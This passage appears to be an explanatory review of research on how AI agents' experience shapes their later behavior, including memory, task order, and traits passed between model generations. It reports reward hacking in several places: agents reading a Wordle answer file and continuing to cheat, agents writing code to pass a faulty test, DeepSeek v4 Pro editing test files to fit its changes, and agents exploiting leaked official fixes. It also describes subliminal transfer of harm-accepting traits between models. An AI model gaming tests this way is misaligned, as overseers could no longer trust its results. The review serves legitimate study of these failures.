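When a helpful interval followed a harmful one, seven of the eight agents recovered at the next probe. When the order was reversed, five of the eight lost part of their gain. Yang and colleagues conclude that recent experience dominates and that agents regain helpful effects more easily than they keep them.

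The result counts against a simple imprinting view, in which the first few tasks fix an agent's later performance. Five later tasks were enough to move most of the agents in either direction. It is weaker evidence that recent tasks count for *more* than early ones. Suppose five helpful tasks alone raise the score by 10 points, five harmful ones alone lower it by 10, and an agent that has met both ends up at a weighted average. The two mixed orders would then look like this:

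| Weight of the first interval | Helpful, then harmful | Harmful, then helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +10, then +4 | −10, then −4 |
| 50% | +10, then 0 | −10, then 0 |
| 30% | +10, then −4 | −10, then +4 |

In every row, the agent loses part or all of its gain after the switch to harmful tasks and recovers after the switch to helpful ones, even in the first row, where early experience counts more than twice as much as recent experience. The rows differ in which task order finishes higher, and you can't tell which by counting losses and recoveries.

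BGE-M3 RAG shows how this can happen without any preference for new records. It retrieves records by similarity, so it draws from the same ten tasks whether the helpful or the harmful ones came first. Switching to harmful tasks changes its store from all helpful records to half helpful and half harmful.

The delays between the two intervals and the last probe are also unequal, a problem the crossed test avoids. The first interval ends five tasks before that probe, and the second ends just before it. Running forty ordinary tasks between the second interval and the probe would make the delays nearly equal, at 45 and 40 tasks, and would also show whether any effect of the ten tasks lasts.

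The experiment also measured programming skill. An agent that quickly changes how it writes code might be slower to change how much risk it takes or how readily it asks permission.

Results from one base model also may not carry over to others. In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of learning from experience on three models, with three arrangements of the tasks. Learning raised GPT-5.4's average score in only 4 of the 15 combinations of method and arrangement, compared with 14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 for Claude Opus 4.7. If the model affects whether experience helps, it may also affect how long the effects of experience last.

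### Where a preference for recent work comes from

Some harnesses favor recent material because of how they discard records. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, fed the same records to a memory program in forward and reverse order. The program grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group, so reversing the order changed nearly all the records it kept. When the program had discarded the record supporting the right answer, the model answered 21% of questions correctly. Putting that record back raised accuracy to 88%, while adding a different record raised it only to 28%. A program that kept the first record in each group would have favored early experience just as strongly.

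Task order does not always matter much. In *EASE* (2026), an agent that curates its own skills attempted the same 120 household tasks in six different orders. Its success rate ranged only from 54.2% to 57.5%, a difference of four tasks.

Recent evidence can also fail to override what an agent learned earlier. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from three simulated trading episodes and then reversed the market pattern for two more. None of the methods they tested reliably revised the old rule. This might mean that early experience counts more, but an agent that weighted all five episodes equally could also have kept the old rule, since three episodes supported it and only two contradicted it.

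The effect of bad starting settings mostly faded in an experiment by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, they used a small program to decide when an agent should consult its memory, and started it with good, blank or deliberately bad settings. The agents succeeded on 46.7%, 33.3% and 26.7% of the first 30 tasks, respectively, and on 74.0%, 73.1% and 71.2% of the next 104. The gap between good and bad settings shrank from 20 points to less than 3.

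The program's learning rule explains why. It keeps a value Q for each memory action, such as a deep search, and updates that value after each task:

new Q = old Q + α × (latest result − old Q)

After n updates, a setting's starting value has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ. If α were 0.1, that weight would be about 4% after 30 updates. New results have the same influence however old the agent is, unlike in the urn, where each new ball matters less than the one before. The rule can correct only the settings it updates, so it would leave an old instruction file unchanged.

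### Filtering experience when the agent uses it

Yang and colleagues used their findings to design a filter, Selective Experience Use. After the agent retrieves stored experience, a separate model call compares it with the current task before it enters the context. The filter keeps the experience unchanged if it is useful in full, replaces it with a short summary if only the general pattern applies, and otherwise leaves it out.

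The researchers tested the filter with three of the agents on 20 sequences per condition. Forgetting fell in all 12 combinations of agent, task set and history. After harmful programming histories, forgetting fell by 16.84 points for HippoRAG-v2 and 13.07 for AWM. The reductions on tool tasks were much smaller, ranging from 0.50 to 3.76 points. Forward transfer improved in 10 of the 12 combinations.

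Filtering also removed some useful material. AutoSkill's average score on programming tasks fell by 2.2 points after helpful histories and 3.3 after harmful ones. AutoSkill already selects among its skills before using them, so the second filter may have discarded some it needed.

The filter doesn't write its decisions back to memory, so misleading records stay in the store. Much of the forgetting therefore came from interference when the agent used its memory, not from a permanent loss of ability. This suggests that an overseer could reverse the forgetting without first finding every bad record. But the filter ran throughout each sequence, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would repair an agent that had gone without it for 100 tasks. Turning the filter on only before the last probe would test that.

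A related method screens experience earlier, when the agent updates its memory. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) shuffled a stream of training tasks and found that the final memory's test score depended on their order. The paper attributes this to updates that respond too strongly to the current task. Accepting only selected updates raised the scores and made them vary less.

### Up to forty tasks without a reset

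In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) kept the order fixed and studied what changes when an agent does ordinary tasks one after another in the same session. They arranged 255 personal-assistant tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark into 20 sequences of 4 to 20 tasks. The agent used a simulated phone through the OpenClaw harness. Its conversation, memory and files persisted between tasks, as did the emails and calendar entries it had created. The researchers ordered the tasks so that completing one correctly never made a later one impossible, though the agent's mistakes could still disrupt later ones.

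They also built 11 sequences from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues. Each sequence contained up to 40 issues from one project. Before each issue, they reset the project's code to the correct starting point but kept the conversation and the agent's own files. To see the effect of this persistence, they also ran every task alone in a fresh session.

The average for software issues hides large differences among the results. In each cell, the first figure is for tasks done alone and the second is for the same tasks done in sequence.

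| Model | Average success | Solved in all three runs | Output per task (tokens) | Turns before the first edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 51.0% → 50.2% | 44.0% → 40.0% | 14,600 → 7,900 | 19.7 → 12.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% → 53.6% | 44.5% → 36.9% | 31,300 → 25,100 | 10.4 → 8.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% → 44.3% | 41.2% → 30.5% | 31,100 → 12,600 | 22.0 → 13.0 |

GPT-5.4's average success rate barely changed, but it solved fewer issues consistently. All three models inspected fewer files and started editing sooner. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, this mostly avoided unnecessary work, since they already had context on the project. DeepSeek v4 Pro made broad edits early and then changed existing test files to fit them. It made 542 such test changes when it worked on the issues in sequence, compared with 56 when it worked on them separately.

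On the assistant tasks, agents increasingly wrote small programs to process information and saved them in their home folders for later. One program fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. Agents reused it in later tasks, where it would miss any contacts past the 130th. Across 1,574 runs with programs of this general kind, runs succeeded 77.2% of the time when the program stopped at a fixed limit and 86.7% when it checked for remaining records. Like the faulty lessons in agents' memory, the programs with fixed limits worked often enough that the mistake was easy to miss. The researchers didn't assign the programs at random, so harder tasks or weaker models may account for part of the difference in success rates.

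Enlarging the context window from 200,000 to a million tokens didn't help. All three models solved fewer software issues in sequence, and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower than when it attempted the same issues separately.

Summarizing the conversation history partly reversed the models' habit of doing less work. In the two issues before a summary, Opus 4.6 wrote half as much as it did when given each issue by itself. In the two issues after, it wrote 60% as much. DeepSeek v4 Pro's output rose from 29% to 46% by the same measure. Part of this habit must therefore depend on details in the recent conversation that the summary removes. Success rates did not measurably improve when the models did more work after a summary.

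### Training on task sequences

Froger and colleagues then tried to train a model to handle accumulated history better. They had Muse Glimmer-30B work through assistant tasks until the session held about 100,000 tokens of its own successes, failures and summaries. From that saved point, the model attempted the next six tasks eight times, and they adjusted its weights based on the results.

The reward for task i depended partly on how well the later tasks went:

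Rᵢ = 0.85 × rᵢ + 0.15 × (average r of the later tasks)

where r is the score for a single task. For the sixth task, the reward was just its own score. A model that solves a task but leaves behind a misleading program can therefore lose some reward for it later.

The base model solved 45.8% of the software issues when it handled each one separately but only 25.6% when it handled them in sequence, a gap of 20.2 points. Training on separate tasks left the gap at 21.9 points, while training on sequences cut it to 6.0. The sequence training used only assistant tasks, so the improvement carried over to a different kind of work. The model trained on sequences also ran tests more often, in 2.7 turns per issue instead of 1.1.

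Most of the recovery came from training with a long history already in the context. A control model that trained on one task at a time after the same 100,000 tokens did almost as well, with a gap of 6.3 points. Training on six tasks in a row mainly reduced the model's output, by 21 to 41% compared with the control. Rewarding the model for later tasks raised success slightly, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a benefit.

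Unlike clearing an agent's memory, this correction keeps the old conversation and files but makes the model better at identifying which parts of them are reliable. Only the developer can make this change, and the researchers tested it on a single model.

### Early tasks or accumulated length

None of these results separates the influence of the first tasks from the effect of a long history. By task 30, an agent has a longer context and more files than at task 2, and all its work has come after the same opening tasks. Froger and colleagues never changed the task order, so they couldn't test whether different opening tasks would have led to different habits.

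On the assistant tasks, the agents already worked less on the second task, long before the context was full, so one earlier task was enough to start the change. A task's place in the sequence had no clear relation to whether persistence helped or harmed it. With the million-token context, however, the reduction in effort on software issues grew toward the end of each sequence, which suggests that the amount of history matters too.

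*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) separated the content of past experience from its length. Agents did one, three or ten similar tasks with a simple service such as a calendar, then a final task. For some agents, one detail of the service had changed without notice, such as the name of the field for an event's participants. The service still accepted requests in the old form but ignored that field, so the agents saw no error.

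| Earlier tasks | Success if the service had changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 26% |

Agents whose experience was still valid succeeded 97 to 100% of the time with the same number of earlier tasks, so the length of the history alone can't explain the failures. The agents that failed repeated what had worked before, and more repetitions made them less likely to notice the change. But all the earlier tasks favored the same behavior, so this experiment can't show whether the first task influenced the agents more than the tenth.

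A good habit can carry over in the same way. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the stored result, the agents copied the check and succeeded on 88% of the final tasks after a change. The success rate was 58% when the researchers' version had no checking step, and 46% when the agents had done the earlier task on their own. An owner could apply this at launch by including a check in the first example an agent sees, although the experiment followed the habit for only one further task.

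An experimenter could measure the influence of early tasks without rerunning a whole sequence. She would copy an agent just before task 40, then replace the record of tasks 1 to 5 in one copy and the record of tasks 30 to 34 in another with unrelated text of the same length. If the first replacement changed the agent's work more, the early records would still have more direct influence than the later ones. The agent's saved programs would need separate treatment, since they could preserve an early assumption after its record was gone.

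Froger and colleagues accidentally saw one early discovery have a large effect. In a pilot run they excluded from the results, a misconfigured container gave agents access to hidden project history that contained the official fixes. Agents working in sequence learned to look there during the first tasks, and by the third task they were solving every issue. The trick never appeared when each task started in a fresh session, because every reset erased what the agent had discovered.

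## Repeated cheating and declining cooperation: habits that form during a run

In Froger and colleagues' pilot run, agents found the official fixes within their first few tasks and kept using them. Other agents behave well for some time before they develop a lasting bad habit. Researchers have seen this in word games, programming problems and games of cooperation.

### Ten games of Wordle beside an answer file

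Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task as intended. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built games with deliberate flaws so that a program could record whether an agent exploited them. One game was Wordle, which gives the player a few guesses to find a secret five-letter word and shows after each guess which letters are right. The agent could also look through a set of files, one of which contained the secret word. The program recorded a cheat whenever the agent read that file.

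To study longer runs, the researchers had each agent play ten games in a row with full memory of the earlier ones. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 of these sequences, for a total of 600 games. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this setup.

The other three models often played several games, winning some and losing some, before they first opened the file. After that, they almost always cheated again. Roth and colleagues graph the rates without giving exact values and call the behavior "addictive."

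### Habit, knowledge and differences between runs

A cheat can predict further cheating even if it has no effect on the agent. Suppose that in half of all runs the agent has a 90% chance of cheating in every game, and in the other half it has a 10% chance. The overall rate is 50%. But if the agent has just cheated, the run is probably one with the 90% chance, so the chance that the agent cheats in the next game is 82%.

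Differences between runs can't easily explain why the first cheat often came late, though. A run with a 90% chance of cheating per game would usually cheat in the first game. A run with a 20% chance would take five games on average, but would then cheat in only one game out of five. If the same runs started late and then cheated nearly every time, something must have changed during the run. The pooled repeat rate doesn't quite show that they did, because it mostly describes runs that started early. A run that first cheats in game 2 contributes eight later games to the rate, while one that first cheats in game 9 contributes only one.

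The only change may have been that the agent had learned where to find the file. In one game, Gemini noted that it had used a file in the previous game and considered whether the same approach would work again.

In another of the paper's experiments, Qwen and Kimi cheated in every run when the instructions gave the location of the answer file. They never cheated when they had to find the file themselves, even if it was in their home folder. Knowing the location can therefore have a large effect even on models that haven't cheated before, although naming the file in the instructions may also have looked like permission to use it.

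A habit of cheating here means that having cheated makes an agent more likely to cheat again, even when it knows no more than an agent that hasn't cheated. To test for this, an experimenter could let an agent play five honest games with no answer file available, then make three copies of it. She would write a different sixth game into each copy's history and let all three continue playing with the file available.

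| What happens in the sixth game | Later cheating if knowledge is the cause | Later cheating if habit is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plays normally | 10% | 10% |
| A notice gives the file's location and confirms that the answer in it is correct, but the agent doesn't open it | 85% | 15% |
| The agent sees the same notice, opens the file and wins | 85% | 85% |

Comparing the first two copies measures the effect of knowledge, and comparing the last two measures the effect of having cheated. Since all three are copies of one agent, differences between runs can't affect the comparison. The experimenter has to write the sixth game herself, because if the agents chose whether to open the file, agents more prone to cheating would end up in the last group.

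Even if the repeated cheating were a habit, it would not be an addiction, which persists despite a reason to stop. The Wordle instructions didn't forbid reading other files and cheating carried no penalty, so an agent that had once decided the file was fair to use had no reason to change its mind. Roth and colleagues argue that repeated cheating is probably deliberate, which is plausible, but a deliberate choice may be easy to change. In their single-game tests, telling the agents not to cheat lowered the cheating rate for every model, though not to zero. Giving the same instruction after the first cheat in a ten-game sequence would show whether agents can stop.

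### Cheating that carried over to a new problem

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports an experiment that rules out differences between runs as an explanation. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told them not to write special code for particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer anyway.

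Some agents could see a teammate's cheat on the first problem, labeled as accepted, while others saw an empty record. All of them then worked on a second problem in the same conversation with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. Vaid decided which agents saw the cheat, so the gap can't be due to some runs being more prone to cheating from the start.

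The second problem had a different faulty test, so the agents couldn't reuse their old answer the way they could reuse the location of the Wordle file. They could still reuse the method, and they had learned that the system accepted it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing a cheat from that of committing one, because agents that saw an accepted cheat nearly always copied it.

A related test suggests that an agent's own past behavior doesn't influence it more than a teammate's does. All 84 agents copied a cheat when Vaid presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when he presented it as their own earlier attempt. If agents cheated mainly to stay consistent with their own behavior, the second number should have been higher.

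The effect seems to have come mainly from the conversation itself. In another experiment, most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. The fresh agent cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32% of the time if it had not.

The share of agents that copied a cheat fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record explained that an audit had later reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. One of the models Vaid tested, Claude Opus 5.5, never started cheating. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

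*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes sessions in which a correct decision on one item makes an agent more likely to break a rule on a similar one. An overseer who looks only for the first bad action could miss the correct decision that led to it.

### Cooperation and the length of the visible record

Agents that play against each other can also settle into a pattern that none of them started with. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. In their Public Goods Game, three players each receive a point per round and either keep it or put it in a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so a player who contributes a point gets only half a point back. Each player ends the round with 1.5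 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if nobody does.

Seven models played this and three similar games for up to 500 rounds. The agents were told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another with the same partners, which gave them a reason to build trust. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

Agents that saw no past rounds seldom cooperated in most of the games. Cooperation was usually highest when they could see a few rounds, and in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game it fell as they saw more. These are some of the cooperation rates:

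| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout, Public Goods Game | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

The first four rows are among the 18 declines. The fourth is one of the small ones, but in 15 of the 18, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points between the 2-round and 80-round settings. The game mattered as much as the model. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever it could see at least one past round, but almost stopped cooperating in the Trust Game. In a different kind of task, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) also found that earlier context could draw agents away from their assigned goals, and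 that how much it did so depended heavily on the environment.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to a cycle of retaliation. Suppose a player defects (makes the selfish choice) in round 5. If players can see only the past two rounds, that defection is no longer visible by round 8, but if they can see 80, it stays visible through round 85. Each retaliation also adds another defection to the record, so small differences between runs can grow. With 80 rounds of history in the Public Goods Game, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate had a standard deviation of 24 points, compared with 0.2 points with two rounds. Both figures are rough because there were only three runs per setting.

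Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. In the Trust Game with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first and 100% of the time when it gave only its choice, the largest such difference in the study. Removing the reasoning did not always help, however. In the Public Goods Game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

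### Seventy-eight invented rounds

Agents that see 80 rounds have both more text to read and more defections to react to. To separate these two effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game but replaced all but the most recent with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The first column below comes from the main experiment, in which agents saw two real rounds and no invented ones.

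| Model | 2 real rounds | 2 real, 78 invented | 40 real, 40 invented | 80 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 84.0% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 36.3% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 97.4% | 31.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0% | 87.9% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 45.4% | 28.5% | 34.8% |

With 78 invented rounds, every model cooperated more than it did with 80 real ones, so the length of the history can't have been the main cause of the decline. This increase in cooperation shrank as more real rounds became visible and had mostly disappeared with 40 real rounds.

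In both of the settings in the first two columns, the agents saw two real rounds, but all five models cooperated more when 78 invented cooperative rounds came before them. The invented rounds therefore increased cooperation beyond the gain from hiding old defections.

The invented rounds were in place throughout each run, so the experiment prevented a collapse rather than repairing one, but it is still good evidence that a repair could work. Because the weights are fixed, replacing the old rounds with invented ones for a pair that had stopped cooperating would put the agents in the same position as a pair in the experiment that had just defected twice. The averages don't show whether they would recover from there. An overseer would also hesitate to give an agent a false history, since an agent that wrongly believes its partner has cooperated 78 times is easy to exploit.

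Replacing the partner would be another useful test. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collusion between language models kept the same participants throughout each run, as Liu and colleagues did in their games. If an agent that has stopped cooperating resumes cooperation with a new partner, it was responding to the old one. If it keeps defecting while it can still see the old record, it has generalized from the old partner to others.

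### Training a model to look ahead

Models that kept cooperating wrote more about future rounds and mutual benefit in their reasoning, and less about risk and past betrayals. To test whether this style of reasoning mattered, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, whose cooperation had declined in all four games, on 1,751 examples of it from the Public Goods Game. The training added a small set of adjustable weights and left the original ones unchanged.

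With 80 rounds visible, cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. It also rose in the games the model had not trained on, from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma, where players earn the most as a group when they all make the highest claim. But in the Traveler's Dilemma, some runs with intermediate history lengths still collapsed into defection.

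The researchers chose the training examples for their reasoning, not for the action that followed, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate regardless of its reasoning. To test this, researchers could train another copy on equally cooperative examples that lack the forward-looking reasoning. They could also pair the model with a partner that always defects, because a model that reasons about the future should eventually stop cooperating with it.

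Liu and colleagues present the training as a test of their explanation, not as a practical remedy. Like Froger and colleagues' training on task sequences, it requires the ability to retrain the model.

### When the first lapse comes

An owner who reviewed a Wordle agent after its third game could easily have found nothing wrong, even if the agent opened the answer file in game six and every game after that. The decisive moment was the first cheat, which could come at any point after launch. A review triggered by that cheat would have caught the problem, which a review scheduled for the first day would have missed.

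The start of a run could still be a sensitive period in the cooperation games. In round 3, a single defection is half of the visible record. The record stops growing at 80 rounds, so in round 200, after a long spell of cooperation, a defection is only one round in 80 and should have less effect. A defection in round 400 should have the same effect as one in round 100. Liu and colleagues didn't plant defections at different times, so this remains a prediction.

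How easily an owner can correct a late lapse depends on where the agent has stored it. Most of the carry-over in Vaid's experiment disappeared when a fresh agent took over with the old agent's notes, which would take an owner very little effort. The same step would fail for a Wordle agent that had written the location of the answer file in its notes.

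## Behavior rules passed from one model generation to the next

A fresh agent that takes over from one with a habit of cheating usually runs on the same model. Developers also replace the models themselves every few months. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an article from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons why a new model may still have the old one's habits.

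OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude are published documents that describe how each company's models should behave. Both companies present them as provisional. In the passages Forethought quotes, OpenAI writes that the Model Spec aims to apply "0-3 months ahead of the present," and Anthropic that its constitution "is likely to change in important ways." Forethought argues that today's rules will still have a large influence on much later models. Extremely capable, long-running agents that are in use everywhere could end up following rules written for weaker models that people used briefly. The rules might also become so familiar that nobody notices they could have been different.

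Forethought describes four channels for this influence: training data, company procedures, the habits of users and developers, and public norms.

### Correct answers from a careless teacher

Companies often give a current model problems with checkable answers and train the next model on its successful attempts. Since they select these attempts for being correct, one could object that there is no reason for the old model's values to carry over.

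Forethought replies with an experiment in which researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, then kept only the attempts in which it hadn't cheated. A second model trained on these attempts still became more inclined to cheat. But the attempts included the first model's reasoning, in which it sometimes considered cheating, so the second model could have learned the tendency from those explicit passages.

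Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used material with no such hints. (They call any behavioral shift that comes from the teacher model an imprint, whether or not it happens early.) They trained one copy of the teacher, Qwen3-32B, to accept risks to people to reach a goal and another to avoid them. Both copies then answered science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly. They trained smaller student models on the answers and gave the students workplace scenarios in which reaching a goal would put people at risk.

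Students of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option much more often than students of the harm-accepting one. The rates were 58.7% versus 31.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 51.5% versus 28.1% for Granite-4.1-8B, which comes from a different company. Standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests showed no consistent difference, so a company relying on them could have missed the change. The effect was weaker with a second family of teachers, and one student hardly changed.

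Part of the signal was in about 2% of the positions in the text, where the two teachers would have continued with different words. Leaving these positions out of training cut the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce the gap. Having another model rewrite the answers did not eliminate the effect.

Tang and Yen then tried to correct the students with preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it toward the better one. These are the shares of scenarios in which the students avoided harm:

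| Student | Teacher | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unmodified | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Unmodified | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |

The Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher ended up far more careful than the unmodified teacher's student had been before correction. This supports a doubt Forethought itself raised, that a company can overcome inherited behavior by training against it if the behavior is specific and easy to notice. But the correction was imprecise, because it also reduced how often the same student chose the practical option when only property was at risk, from 93% to 75%. Some of the teacher's influence also remained. The gap between the two Granite students shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0, and the gap between the two Qwen students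 only from 14.6 to 12.8.

These figures also suggest what might happen over several generations. The unmodified and harm-accepting teachers differed by 25.7 points, and about half of that difference remained in the corrected Qwen students. If half survived each time, the difference after n generations would be

25.7 × 0.5ⁿ

or about 3 points after three generations. A trait that passes only through training data would then fade, unless something kept renewing it.

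### How far the laboratory results carry

Behavior may pass less reliably between models in a developer's actual training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme version, in which a teacher model told to love a certain animal writes only number sequences and a student model trained on them picks up the preference. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small added set. It also depended on the surrounding text. One student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when its instructions identified it as ChatGPT, as they had in training, and in 0.9% when they identified it as Qwen.

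Tang and Yen also trained small sets of added weights, so their effect might shrink under full training too. However, answers written in ordinary language may carry more of a teacher's character than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that hidden traits pass much less easily between different models than between copies of the same one. How much a company's next model inherits may therefore depend on how closely it is related to the last.

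Other results suggest that small experiments understate the risk. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how much filtered, off-topic data a student received from a teacher set up to be evil. The student gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A company that tested only a small sample of its training data could therefore approve a collection that causes unsafe behavior at full size. Reading every example might not help either. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) points out that each record of an agent's work can pass inspection while the collection as a whole still carries a signal.

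Forethought adds that models may also learn from what people write about them online. In experiments, models trained on text about misbehaving AI systems behaved worse, but later training removed most of this effect.

### Goblins in GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a habit that spread through several of the company's released models. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI later traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward used to train that personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

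The habit also grew in training samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made the model mention goblins more often, and some of those answers became training examples that reinforced the habit.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5 on examples that contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to instruct the model to avoid them in Codex, its programming tool.

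Old outputs probably helped carry the habit forward, but OpenAI's account isn't enough to separate their effect from that of the reward, which kept reinforcing the habit. OpenAI could have filtered the data before GPT-5.5 started training. Afterward, it had to suppress the habit with an instruction or wait for another model. A search for "goblin" finds most of the relevant examples, but no search term would find a subtler habit, such as a slight tolerance for risk.

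### Why a company might keep its old rules

A written rule can also last because changing it takes effort. Forethought gives four reasons:

- Legal, technical and safety teams have agreed on the current text, as have executives and outside parties, and a major rewrite would mean consulting them all again.
- The company may have built its training process around a certain style of rule.
- The current rules have been through billions of conversations, so the company knows most of the ways they fail. A rewrite would have faults that nobody has found yet.
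- The people who wrote the rules are attached to them.

Forethought expects changes to be small and gradual, based on the general tendencies of large companies. It doesn't examine how the documents have changed, and OpenAI's record is mixed.

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec reorganized the whole document. Previously, some rules stood above the "chain of command," which ranks whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* explains that the new version put every other rule inside the chain, so whoever controls the top level can change them. The smaller update of August 18, 2026 mostly clarified existing points, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, but it also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits and removed outdated guidance for models that predated step-by-step reasoning. Forethought worries about rules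 like that guidance, which outlive the weaker models they were written for.

These revisions show that large changes are possible, but they don't show whether the first rules are more likely to last than later ones. A researcher could use OpenAI's public repository of Model Spec versions to compare the share of original rules that survived their first year with the share of later rules that did. She would have to compare rules of similar importance, since a ban on helping to build weapons would probably survive whenever OpenAI had added it. She would also have to test the models, because a company can change a rule's wording without changing what its models do.

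Forethought is most concerned about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly design better successors, which design better ones still. If a model's intelligence doubled every week for two or three months, the people in charge would face many urgent decisions, and might reuse the previous model's rules each week just to avoid making one more. A system could then end up with rules designed for a far less capable one.

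AI systems could also help rewrite the rules, which might speed up revision. Forethought doubts this for two reasons. AI systems may remain better at AI research than at deciding how a model should behave, because success is easier to measure in research. Developers who suspected a model of working against them would also not want it to write its successor's rules. Forethought acknowledges that people dispute whether an intelligence explosion is likely at all.

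### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

Users and developers can make a model's behavior hard for the company to change. Forethought expects this effect to be strongest where other software relies on the behavior. For example, the owner of a homework app that depends on its model to refuse dangerous requests would have to build a separate filter if the next model were more permissive. Forethought compares such expectations to technical standards like the error codes that websites return, which are hard to change because so much software relies on them.

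The clearest example of resistance from ordinary users followed the removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI released the model on May 13, 2024. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates from the company's records that it remained the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o.

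Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. OpenAI restored the model for paying users, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In October he promised to keep it available to paying adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

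On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Business and education customers could use the model in their own customized assistants until April 3 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), and outside developers could keep building on it.

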